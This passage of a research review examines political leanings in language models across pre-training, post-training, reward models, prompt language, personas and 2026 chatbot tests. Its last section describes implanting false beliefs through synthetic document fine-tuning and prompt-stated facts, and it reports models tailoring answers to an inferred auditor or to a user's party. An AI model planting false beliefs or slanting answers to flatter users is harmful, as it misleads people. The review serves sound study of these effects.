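| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent count this as movement toward the maker's side, so six of the seven model families fit that pattern and Yi is the exception. If the directions were random, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

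"The maker's side" is a loose description, however. The post-trained Mistral model disfavoured France, its maker's own country, when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). GLM's base model had strong preferences between countries, which post-training mostly removed, the reverse of what happened in the other five families. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" version had already learned from instructions and leave it out when they describe base models as near neutral, but they still count its shift.

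Qwen is the strongest case of a national lean. Its preference for China survived three rewordings of the question, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by about half. The model also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to another called Bretherland, so it can prefer one country without drawing on facts about China.

Even so, the forced choice exaggerates how strongly Qwen favors China when it can write, so the direction of these models' preferences is more trustworthy than their strength. When the researchers let the post-trained models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and it picked China's side in only about half of its 60 answers. GLM moved from near neutral to clearly against China.

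Forced choice may also understate what base models have learned. The Mistral base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score reflects a tiny part of its behaviour. The Qwen base model gave them over 99%, which makes its neutral result more credible. But a model trained only to continue text may have learned how Chinese and American newspapers would report the incident, yet not treat the question as a request to take a side. Bladon and Bent concede that they can't fully separate a preference that post-training creates from one that it only reveals.

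Evidence on a related question makes hidden preferences in base models somewhat less likely. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines seven ways in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, can sway a model. Researchers could detect all seven in the internal activity of post-trained models, but only the suggested answer left a clear trace in base models. The study did not test attitudes to countries, but it shows that post-training can create a bias that the base model did not already have.

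### How far both studies can be right

The two studies contradict each other less than Bladon and Bent's title suggests. Post-training also uses data, and OLMo 3's post-training data leans further left than any of its pre-training data. The example dialogues and preference data used in post-training contain less political material (about 2.5% of documents, compared with 5.4% in pre-training), but it is more one-sided. On five of the eight issues, the stance in the dialogues was significantly stronger than in the pre-training text. OLMo 3's own positions leaned the same way at every stage and varied only in strength.

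The studies also cover different subjects. English-language writing may well contain a clear majority for protecting the environment but no comparable majority on whose aircraft was at fault. A base model could then lean one way on the first question and stay neutral on the second without inconsistency. A mixture of fierce partisans on both sides can also be neutral on average, and post-training would then only have to change each side's share of the mixture to produce a lean.

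*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) offers some support for this from a different task, estimating how a group of people would judge something. Post-trained models' answers varied much less than base models' answers, and their estimates were further off on average. If post-training also narrows a model's political answers, a mild lean in the base model could become a nearly constant one in the chatbot.

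So models probably learn their positions in pre-training, along with the rough direction of their lean on domestic policy. Post-training strengthens that lean and, in Qwen's case, seems to have created a national preference that the base model did not show. The argument against trusting models starts from the claim that they reproduce the biases of their data. That claim holds only if "data" includes the small collections that developers choose or commission themselves, which are easier to change than the web.

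Neither study identifies which part of post-training affects the lean. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company intended the preferences they measured or produced them as a side effect of training for helpfulness and caution. They suggest running their scenarios on a model like OLMo 3, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training.

### What reward models favour

One possible cause is the reward model, a second network that many developers use in post-training. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, and may also push it toward any opinion that tends to raise an answer's score.

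*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on American survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly similar across all seven.

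This is hard to reconcile with *EVALUESTEER* (2025), in which reward models chose between responses that expressed different values. The models systematically chose responses with secular and liberal values, including more permissive positions on abortion and homosexuality, less deference to authority and less national pride.

The methods may explain part of the conflict. A reward model that scores all the options similarly will produce nearly even percentages, which will match the most divided group, whatever that group believes. *EVALUESTEER* measures a direct preference between two responses, which is closer to training, and its result better fits the lean of finished chatbots. It also found that an answer's style affects reward models' preferences more than its values do, so the models' political effect may be weaker than their preferences suggest.

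Developers usually build the reward models used in post-training from language models already trained on web text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of the reward models' values come from that earlier training. A lean that first appears in post-training may therefore have come indirectly from the pre-training text.

### The language of the prompt

Pre-training text also differs by language. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), news outlets that governments own or heavily influence supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view. They also wanted to exclude the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them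 into training data rather than to reach readers.

Bladon and Bent's figures are weak evidence that such differences affect base models. When the researchers switched the prompts from English to Chinese, all seven base models moved toward China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-trained models did not move significantly further than their base versions. The models seem to have picked up a national lean in pre-training that appears only when the prompt is in the matching language. But Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the style alone could have moved the answers.

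*Clash of Languages* tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt matters more than the choice of model. For each topic and language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. A classifier trained to tell the first two sets apart then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them.

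Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where these neutral passages fell and the model for 12%, which is the fivefold difference. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language explains about 7.5% of all the variation and the choice of model about 1.5%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between the ten prompts on the same topic in the same language, so the wording of a request mattered far more than the language or the model.

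Each language made the models more conservative on some topics and more progressive on others. The pattern was much the same in every model, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). Shared training text in each language would explain this similarity, but so might the translated prompts, which were the same for every model.

The study also compared how well each model argued the two sides. A judge model rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models were uneven in the same direction, so switching to another company's chatbot will probably not avoid the imbalance.

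### Where chatbots stood in 2026

In June, the *Washington Post* published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test of six models on more than two dozen American political questions. A reporter read each answer, limited to 30 words, and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care.

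Later in the year, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. Each task had a neutral version, a version that asked the model to treat the proposal as a good idea, and one that asked it to treat the proposal as a bad idea. Another model then sorted the resulting 148,302 Swedish texts by how far they supported or opposed the proposal.

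The table compares the two tests for the five companies that both covered. The percentages come from the *Post*'s test, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column gives the number of Swedish proposals, out of 107, for which at least half of the texts a model wrote from a neutral prompt were neutral or balanced.

| Company's model | American questions: only left-leaning arguments | Swedish proposals: mainly neutral text |
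|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 80% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 31 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 43 |

GPT was the most one-sided model in the first test and the most balanced in the second. The tests used different versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, which may explain some of the difference. The thirty-word answers in the first test also left little room for a second opinion, as Anthropic's spokesman objected, while the Swedish texts in the second could run to several hundred words. Gemini still gave both sides in 93% of its short answers, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided responses.

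The two tests also measure different things. A Swedish text counts as one-sided if it supports the proposal, whether the proposal comes from the left or the right. Some of the supposedly neutral prompts also invited support. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a prompt for an essay on why Sweden *should* adopt the euro. This wording may be why no model mostly opposed any proposal under neutral prompts.

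Neither score measures whether an answer is correct. The Decoder points out that on some of the *Post*'s topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus. A one-sided answer may be accurate there, and counting it as bias confuses two of the meanings of "bias" set out earlier.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, stood out from five other models in Sweden. It supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the others averaged −0.03. It opposed a third legal gender, at −0.46 against their +0.83, and was more supportive of prison for children and burqa bans. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Musk's stated wish to move the model closer to his own views. Brookings'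 *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change noticeably as politics shifted in Washington.

Yet Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to the *Post*. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%, and its answers leaned left twelve times more often than right. A developer can evidently shift a chatbot's views on particular topics while leaving most of its inherited lean in place, or advertise a model as conservative without making it conservative.

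The Swedish researchers also measured each model's distance from the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Closeness is also a doubtful measure, because the parties' positions are all coded as ±1 or ±2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score zero every time, so it would be closest to whichever party had the most moderate answers, without necessarily agreeing with that party about anything.

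Chatbots generally avoided naming a party outright before Spain's general election, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

### What political questionnaires measure

Much of the older evidence for a left-wing lean comes from questionnaires designed for people. The best known, the Political Compass Test, asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that a model's position changes with the phrasing of the prompt and after further training. Training on politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, moved the scores as much as training on political text. Reading formulae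 doesn't change a person's politics, so the test may not measure in a model what it measures in people.

Defenders of the test reply that it reliably finds the direction of the lean. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires, and notes that fixed answer options make it practical to collect millions of responses. Both sides can be right if the questionnaires measure the direction of the lean correctly but not its size.

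Models may also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested free-text answers as well. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones on the Political Compass, so a habit of agreeing would push a model's score to the right. Models still score well to the left, so this habit can't explain their lean.

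More concrete questions can give a different result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the same models on 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on a set of real Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire and centrist on the referendums. The referendum result is more relevant to a voter who wants help with an actual ballot.

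The questionnaire may influence the answers by suggesting who is asking. *Political Bias Audits* argues that models tailor their answers to whoever appears to be testing them, so part of the lean in such tests is sycophancy. Ordinary users also give clues about who they are. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment at Princeton University with 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterm elections. Each asked the same questions from their own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

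With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. It recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, which is hard to notice for a user who sees only one version.

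## How far a prompt can move the views a model expresses

The clues in ChatGPT's memory were faint, and the users who left them weren't trying to influence its answers. A deliberate prompt can supply much stronger clues. If a model is a mixture of viewpoints, a prompt changes the weight on each one, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### How context changes the weights

Let V be a viewpoint and "not V" all the others together. The odds on V are its probability divided by the probability of not V. When the model reads a sentence s, the odds become

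P(V | s) / P(not V | s) = [P(V) / P(not V)] × [P(s | V) / P(s | not V)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before the sentence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often people with the viewpoint write that sentence than people without it. A sentence that both groups write equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the sentences are independent of each other once the viewpoint is fixed, their ratios multiply.

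Suppose one in 1,000 authors in the training text holds some view, and each sentence in a prompt is four times as likely to come from one of those authors as from any other author.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the view | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 999 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 7 | 16,384 to 999 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

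The probability that a model expresses a view follows an S-shaped curve as the prompt gets longer. The first few sentences seem to do very little, the next few change the model's answers almost completely, and further ones make hardly any difference. Even a view held by one author in a million needs only five more sentences to reach even odds. A view's share of the training text can therefore determine whether the model expresses it by default, yet have little effect on whether a prompt can bring it out.

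But the calculation overstates how far a prompt can move the model. Five paraphrases of one slogan provide hardly more evidence than the slogan alone. Some writers also quote or parody a view at length, so adding more slogans won't distinguish a parodist from a believer. The calculation also assumes that the network weighs evidence according to Bayes' rule, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

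Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested that last assumption, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They filled prompts with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured the probability that the next answer would fit the character. As they added exchanges, this probability rose along an S-shaped curve, as the calculation predicts.

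It rose more slowly, however, because later examples had less effect than earlier ones. In the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the number of examples and α is between 0 and 1. If α were one half, the view in the table would need about 25 sentences to reach even odds and about 100 to reach a probability of 99.9%.

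The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour in settings left out of the fitting. This supports the shape of the curve, but the researchers estimated the prior odds from the model's answers, so it doesn't show that those odds match a view's share of the training text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over characters. In its test, a post-trained model's internal state moved almost all the way to the state typical of a character as that character's statements accumulated.

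### Views missing from the training text

If a view never appears in the training text, its prior odds are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Bigelow and colleagues similarly argue that if a model doesn't represent a concept at all, no amount of steering its internal activity will change its belief in that concept.

One reply is that a model can assemble an unfamiliar view from familiar parts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant itself as made this way, from fragments of many speakers. The mixture would then sum over combinations of traits as well as whole authors, and a new combination would have a small prior probability instead of zero.

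*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. This suggests that many characters are mixtures of a few shared qualities, which a model could presumably combine in new ways. But a language model wrote the list of roles, so none was truly unfamiliar. The other 30% of the variation may also include much of what distinguishes one worldview from another.

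### Asking for a political persona

Political personas are a good test of how well models combine familiar views. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They told each model to answer as a centrist or from one of the test's four corners, which combine left or right economics with libertarian or authoritarian social views. They also varied the wording and reordered the options.

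Giving some models a persona moved their scores a long way. Without a persona, the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored −2.73 on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). It scored −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Its answers also varied less with the wording of the prompt when it played the Marxist.

Debevc and colleagues then counted how often a model's most probable answer to individual statements pointed in the requested direction. A model that ignored the content of the statements would score 50%. The averages below leave out the smallest Gemma model, which scored about 50% throughout.

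| Requested persona | Economic answers, seven models | Social answers, seven models | Economic answers, Gemma 27B | Social answers, Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% | 84% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 63% | 85% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% | 89% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 67% | 77% | 81% |

The authoritarian-left persona moved economic answers to the left but had almost no effect on social ones. Refusals don't explain the small effect on social answers, since a search found them in only 0.04% of this persona's written explanations on social questions. The same models could also give authoritarian answers, and did so fairly often when the persona was on the right.

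The most likely explanation is that models associate each political label with a whole set of views. If most left-wing authors in the training text are also socially liberal, the word "left" makes socially liberal answers more likely, which can cancel the effect of "authoritarian". The libertarian-right persona also fits this pattern, since its social answers are less strongly libertarian than those of the libertarian-left persona. Debevc and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from an effect of post-training.

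The questionnaire may also be partly at fault. When playing an authoritarian leftist, the largest Gemma model rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test scores that answer as libertarian, although many authoritarian socialists would have given it.

Larger models followed the personas much better. For the libertarian-left persona, the share of answers on social issues in the intended direction rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 94% in the largest. Detailed descriptions of a persona moved the larger models further than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Four sizes in each family are too few to establish a general law, but a prompt's weak effect on a small model is poor evidence of its effect on larger ones.

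Personas affected practical tasks less than stated opinions. When Debevc and colleagues had the models detect hate speech, the choice of persona typically moved the estimated probability of hate by 0.02 to 0.14, about as much as rewording the instruction did. This may be because the models expressed political views without applying them, or because people with different politics often agree on what counts as hate speech.

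### Asking for a single value

A prompt that asks for only one value avoids the problem of combining several. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers instructed the models to be a "staunch defender" of individual rights in one prompt and of government authority in another.

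In English, the two instructions produced average ratings 3.10 points apart, out of a possible 4. The Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was the most steerable. It scored 2.27 by default and close to 5 when told to defend government authority, strongly endorsing almost every restriction. The same model gave authoritarian answers only about half the time as an authoritarian leftist, but an inability to argue for state power doesn't explain that result.

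Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least and scored only 2.4 when told to defend government authority. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training limits the effect of such instructions. The experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, but it shows that developers can make it difficult to steer a model in one direction, and that the same prompt moves some models much more than others.

Answers also varied with the language of the question, even without an instruction. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, a difference of more than half the average gap between the opposed instructions in English. Most models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The study used machine translation, which may have changed the force of some scenarios, and it didn't check whether Hindi speakers are more willing to accept such restrictions.

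### Changing the language to match a country

Liu and colleagues did compare models with speakers of each language. They covered ten countries, using the World Values Survey score described earlier, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking the questions in a country's main language brought the answers closer to those of its population in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table gives the average score across eight models for two of the countries.

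| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| "Pretend to be from this country" | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and five real survey results | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

For both countries, changing the language helped about as much as asking the model in English to pretend to be from that country. The methods worked better together than alone, but even the best combination closed only about a third of the gap between the models' unsteered answers in English and a perfect match.

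Earlier research on Claude found no such benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. That study inferred the model's opinions from its next-token probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues asked models to state percentages, which may explain the different results. The newer study also covers more models and languages, so its result is the better guide to current chatbots.

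Debevc and colleagues found smaller and less orderly effects on the Political Compass. Changing the language moved a score by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points, and a persona's position stayed recognisable in every language. They suspect that the models use much the same political map in every language and that translation shifts it slightly. Prompting in a language can therefore move answers toward its speakers' views on average without the model having a separate worldview for each language.

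### Giving only one side's arguments

A prompt can also argue for a view without assigning a role. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested five models on 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. Each question came with three to seven short arguments, all for the same side. He collected 50 answers per question and recorded the majority position.

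Agreement usually rose and never fell. When the arguments formed a single paragraph, Llama 3.3's share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 43%, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 13% to 60%. The same arguments laid out as a dialogue raised gpt-oss-120b's share only to 17%. Most positions that were opposed or neutral at the start stayed that way.

When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for other questions, the replacements generally persuaded the models less. He concludes that the models were swayed mostly by the content of the arguments rather than by a tendency to please the user. That doesn't quite follow, because an argument on the topic also indicates what the user probably thinks, and an unrelated one doesn't. A stronger test would present the original arguments alongside a statement that the user disagrees with them.

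He found no clear relationship between the number of arguments and their success, although the Bayesian calculation predicts that more evidence will have more effect. This is weak evidence against the calculation, because the questions with seven arguments were different from those with three. Adding arguments one at a time to the same question would be a fairer comparison.

### Why post-training makes some directions harder

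Post-training can make steering harder by changing the prior odds. As the previous section described, it multiplied Qwen 2.5's odds of siding with China by about 21. If each sentence in a prompt shifts the odds by a factor of four, slightly more than two sentences would cancel that change. A strong default is therefore fairly easy to overcome, as long as the model responds normally to context.

It would matter more if the model became less responsive to its prompt. If each sentence changed the odds by a factor of only 1.5, a view held by one author in 1,000 would need 17 sentences to reach even odds instead of five. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that post-training made three model families better at drawing on what they had already learned, but worse at following examples in the prompt that conflicted with their usual behaviour. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that heavier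 training led to a greater loss.

This helps explain why a post-trained model can play a Marxist on request and still imitate a particular person badly. The word "Marxist" evokes a character the model learned from thousands of texts. But an actual person may want high taxes, strict borders and legal cannabis, and the model has to learn that mixture from the prompt, against its usual associations. However, the training method proposed in *Spectrum Tuning* often restored the lost steerability and sometimes improved on the base model.

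A persona prompt has to move a model away from its default Assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that, in all three models they studied, roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled this default. Consultants and reviewers were near it, while bards and ghosts were far from it. The same dimensions of variation appeared in a base model, so post-training seems to place the Assistant within a range of characters that already existed.

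"The Assistant Axis" concludes that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default Assistant persona. Models asked to play a role close to the Assistant often kept identifying themselves as AI, for example while giving legal advice as a lawyer. A model given a political persona may similarly express the requested opinions in the Assistant's careful manner.

Developers can also target a single persona for suppression. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona that hardly appears by default may still be strong when a prompt asks for it, and proposes training that makes the persona hard to bring out even then. So a model's failure to express a view doesn't show that the view was missing from its training text.

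### Steering that nobody intended

Ordinary conversations can move a model too. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to their Assistant persona, while users' emotional disclosures and pressure on the models to reflect on their own nature drew them away from it. These users may not be trying to change the model's character.

The Princeton experiment measured a similar effect on political answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited participants from five states with competitive Senate races and ran the test from October 31 to November 3, 2026. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models from different companies rated the slant of each answer without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

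ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. To separate the effect of memory from chance, the researchers measured how much an answer with memory usually differed in slant from one without it, then compared that with how much two answers without memory differed. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference. The effect was largest for questions about news.

Some individual answers changed much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges gave the answer the most Democratic rating possible. Both outright endorsements in the study came with memory on. But the researchers chose the Michigan case as an illustration, and a single pair of answers can differ a lot by chance.

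The comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation because, as the Algorithms+Elections Project notes, a chatbot can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The preliminary analysis suggests that ordinary personalisation moves political answers only slightly, far less than explicitly asking for a persona can.

### Recognisable views and caricatures

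In the weak sense, steering a model to an arbitrary viewpoint requires only that its answers be recognisable as expressing that viewpoint. The larger models come close to meeting this standard for well-known sets of views, such as those of the libertarian left, and for single values stated directly in the prompt. They do worse with unusual combinations.

Language models also have trouble expressing moderate views. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to be a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61% by default. But 64% of its economic answers were still left-leaning, compared with 71% by default, and its social answers were as libertarian as before. The instruction mostly produced a milder version of the default viewpoint, which a reader who asked for a centrist's opinion could easily mistake for a change of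 position.

Partisan personas had the opposite problem. When told to answer as an authoritarian leftist, the same model chose one of the two strongest options on 94% of economic statements. Real members of a political group disagree with one another and care little about some issues, so such uniformly strong answers are probably a caricature. The measure exaggerates this somewhat because it counts only the model's most probable answer to each statement, but it does the same for the default answers.

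Ideological labels in a prompt may encourage caricature because of how the training text uses them. People often state their opinions without naming their ideology, while critics, journalists and novelists use the name to present someone as typical of it. A prompt that asks for "a Marxist" may therefore draw on descriptions of Marxists as well as on what Marxists wrote. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona prompts produced stereotypes and exaggerated polarisation.

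Giving a model real survey results from the group it is imitating can help, but not reliably. Adding five such results to the English persona prompt brought the models closer to Chinese opinion but not to German opinion. Comparing a model with surveys also tests only whether it gives the same answers as the group in the same proportions. None of these experiments involved asking people who hold a view whether they recognised the model's reasons as their own.

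## How far retraining and internal edits can change what a model believes

A prompt changes how strongly a model favors each viewpoint it has already learned, and the effect usually ends with the conversation. Retraining changes the numbers inside the network, so it could replace what the model learned instead of selecting from it. But a retrained model may only repeat a new claim without believing it, and we can't tell whether it believes the claim from its answer to a direct question.

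### Three tests of belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted falsehoods in language models and then measured belief depth in three ways. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C); the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

The first test is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for a web page with a baking recipe. They also asked less direct questions, such as which heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs, or what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes would answer these questions as before.

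The second test is whether the model still holds the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. When they let a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer about baking cakes, it mentioned in one answer that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Across six implanted claims, longer reasoning made almost no difference, although the researchers tested at most 1,200 tokens of it, which is short by current standards.

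The third test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the statement the model has just processed is true. The researchers trained the probe on statements they knew to be true or false, such as claims that a named airline is a company, and then applied it to the implanted claims. The cake claim passes if the probe rates 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

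Slocum and colleagues put the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F in their least plausible class, which did worst on all three tests. A model may therefore defend the claim in conversation while its internal activity for that claim still differs from its activity for ordinary knowledge.

### Retraining on synthetic documents

The most successful way to implant a claim was synthetic document fine-tuning, which imitates how a model learned its other facts. For the cake claim, it works as follows.

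1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which bakers use 450°F. It gives reasons for the practice and explains what follows from it.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them and then revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate.
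3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model mentions the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They train a finished chatbot, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to predict the next token of this collection.

As in pre-training, the penalty in the last step doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the model's belief in only the least plausible claims. When asked, the model could easily classify such documents as false, yet training on them still changed its answers. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions also had little effect.

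Variety among the documents mattered more. A set of 40,000 paraphrases of a single description taught the model to answer direct questions about as well as 40,000 varied documents did, but the varied documents made it much better at applying the claim elsewhere.

The researchers compared this method with two that need fewer resources. For the first, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the best one. The second, mechanistic editing, changes a stored association directly. Software finds the layer that links "the best temperature for baking cakes" to "350°F" and alters the network's numbers so that the phrase leads to "450°F". Mechanistic editing suits one-sentence facts, so the researchers had to break each longer story into many small edits, which the model often failed to connect.

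One test implanted the claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. They actually rejected it. The retrained model repeated the invented result, including the margin, even after a warning that it had learned something false. The prompted and mechanistically edited models both gave the real outcome. In general, prompted models used false claims in related tasks but gave them up under pressure, while edited models seldom used them at all.

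### Which falsehoods take hold

How well retraining worked depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims in four classes. The last column of the table gives the results of a stricter probe, trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. For this test they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model.

| Class | Example | Could the stricter probe detect the falsehood? |
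|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| False but conceivable earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Conflicts with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

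Retraining produced robust beliefs in most claims of the first three classes, but beliefs that conflicted with basic knowledge were brittle. After retraining on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used this law to solve physics problems and adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked it to find errors, it could identify the law as false.

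The stricter probe may be detecting side effects of the training documents rather than disbelief. Those documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. Comparing the results with those for true claims implanted in the same way controls for some of these effects, but not for a difference in how surprising the true and false claims are.

Even when an implanted belief was otherwise robust, retrained models often changed their answers if a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. However, a false account from the same search tool misled the unmodified model about as much. Models give a lot of weight to authoritative documents in their context, so this result is weak evidence of how firmly the retrained models held the implanted claim.

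### A model that believes its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train a single model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to believe any fact stated in its prompt. Each training document came after a labelled statement of the fact it assumed. To test the model, the researchers put an unfamiliar falsehood in the same place, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They then asked the model for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that took climate and altitude into account.

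The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. After the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average.

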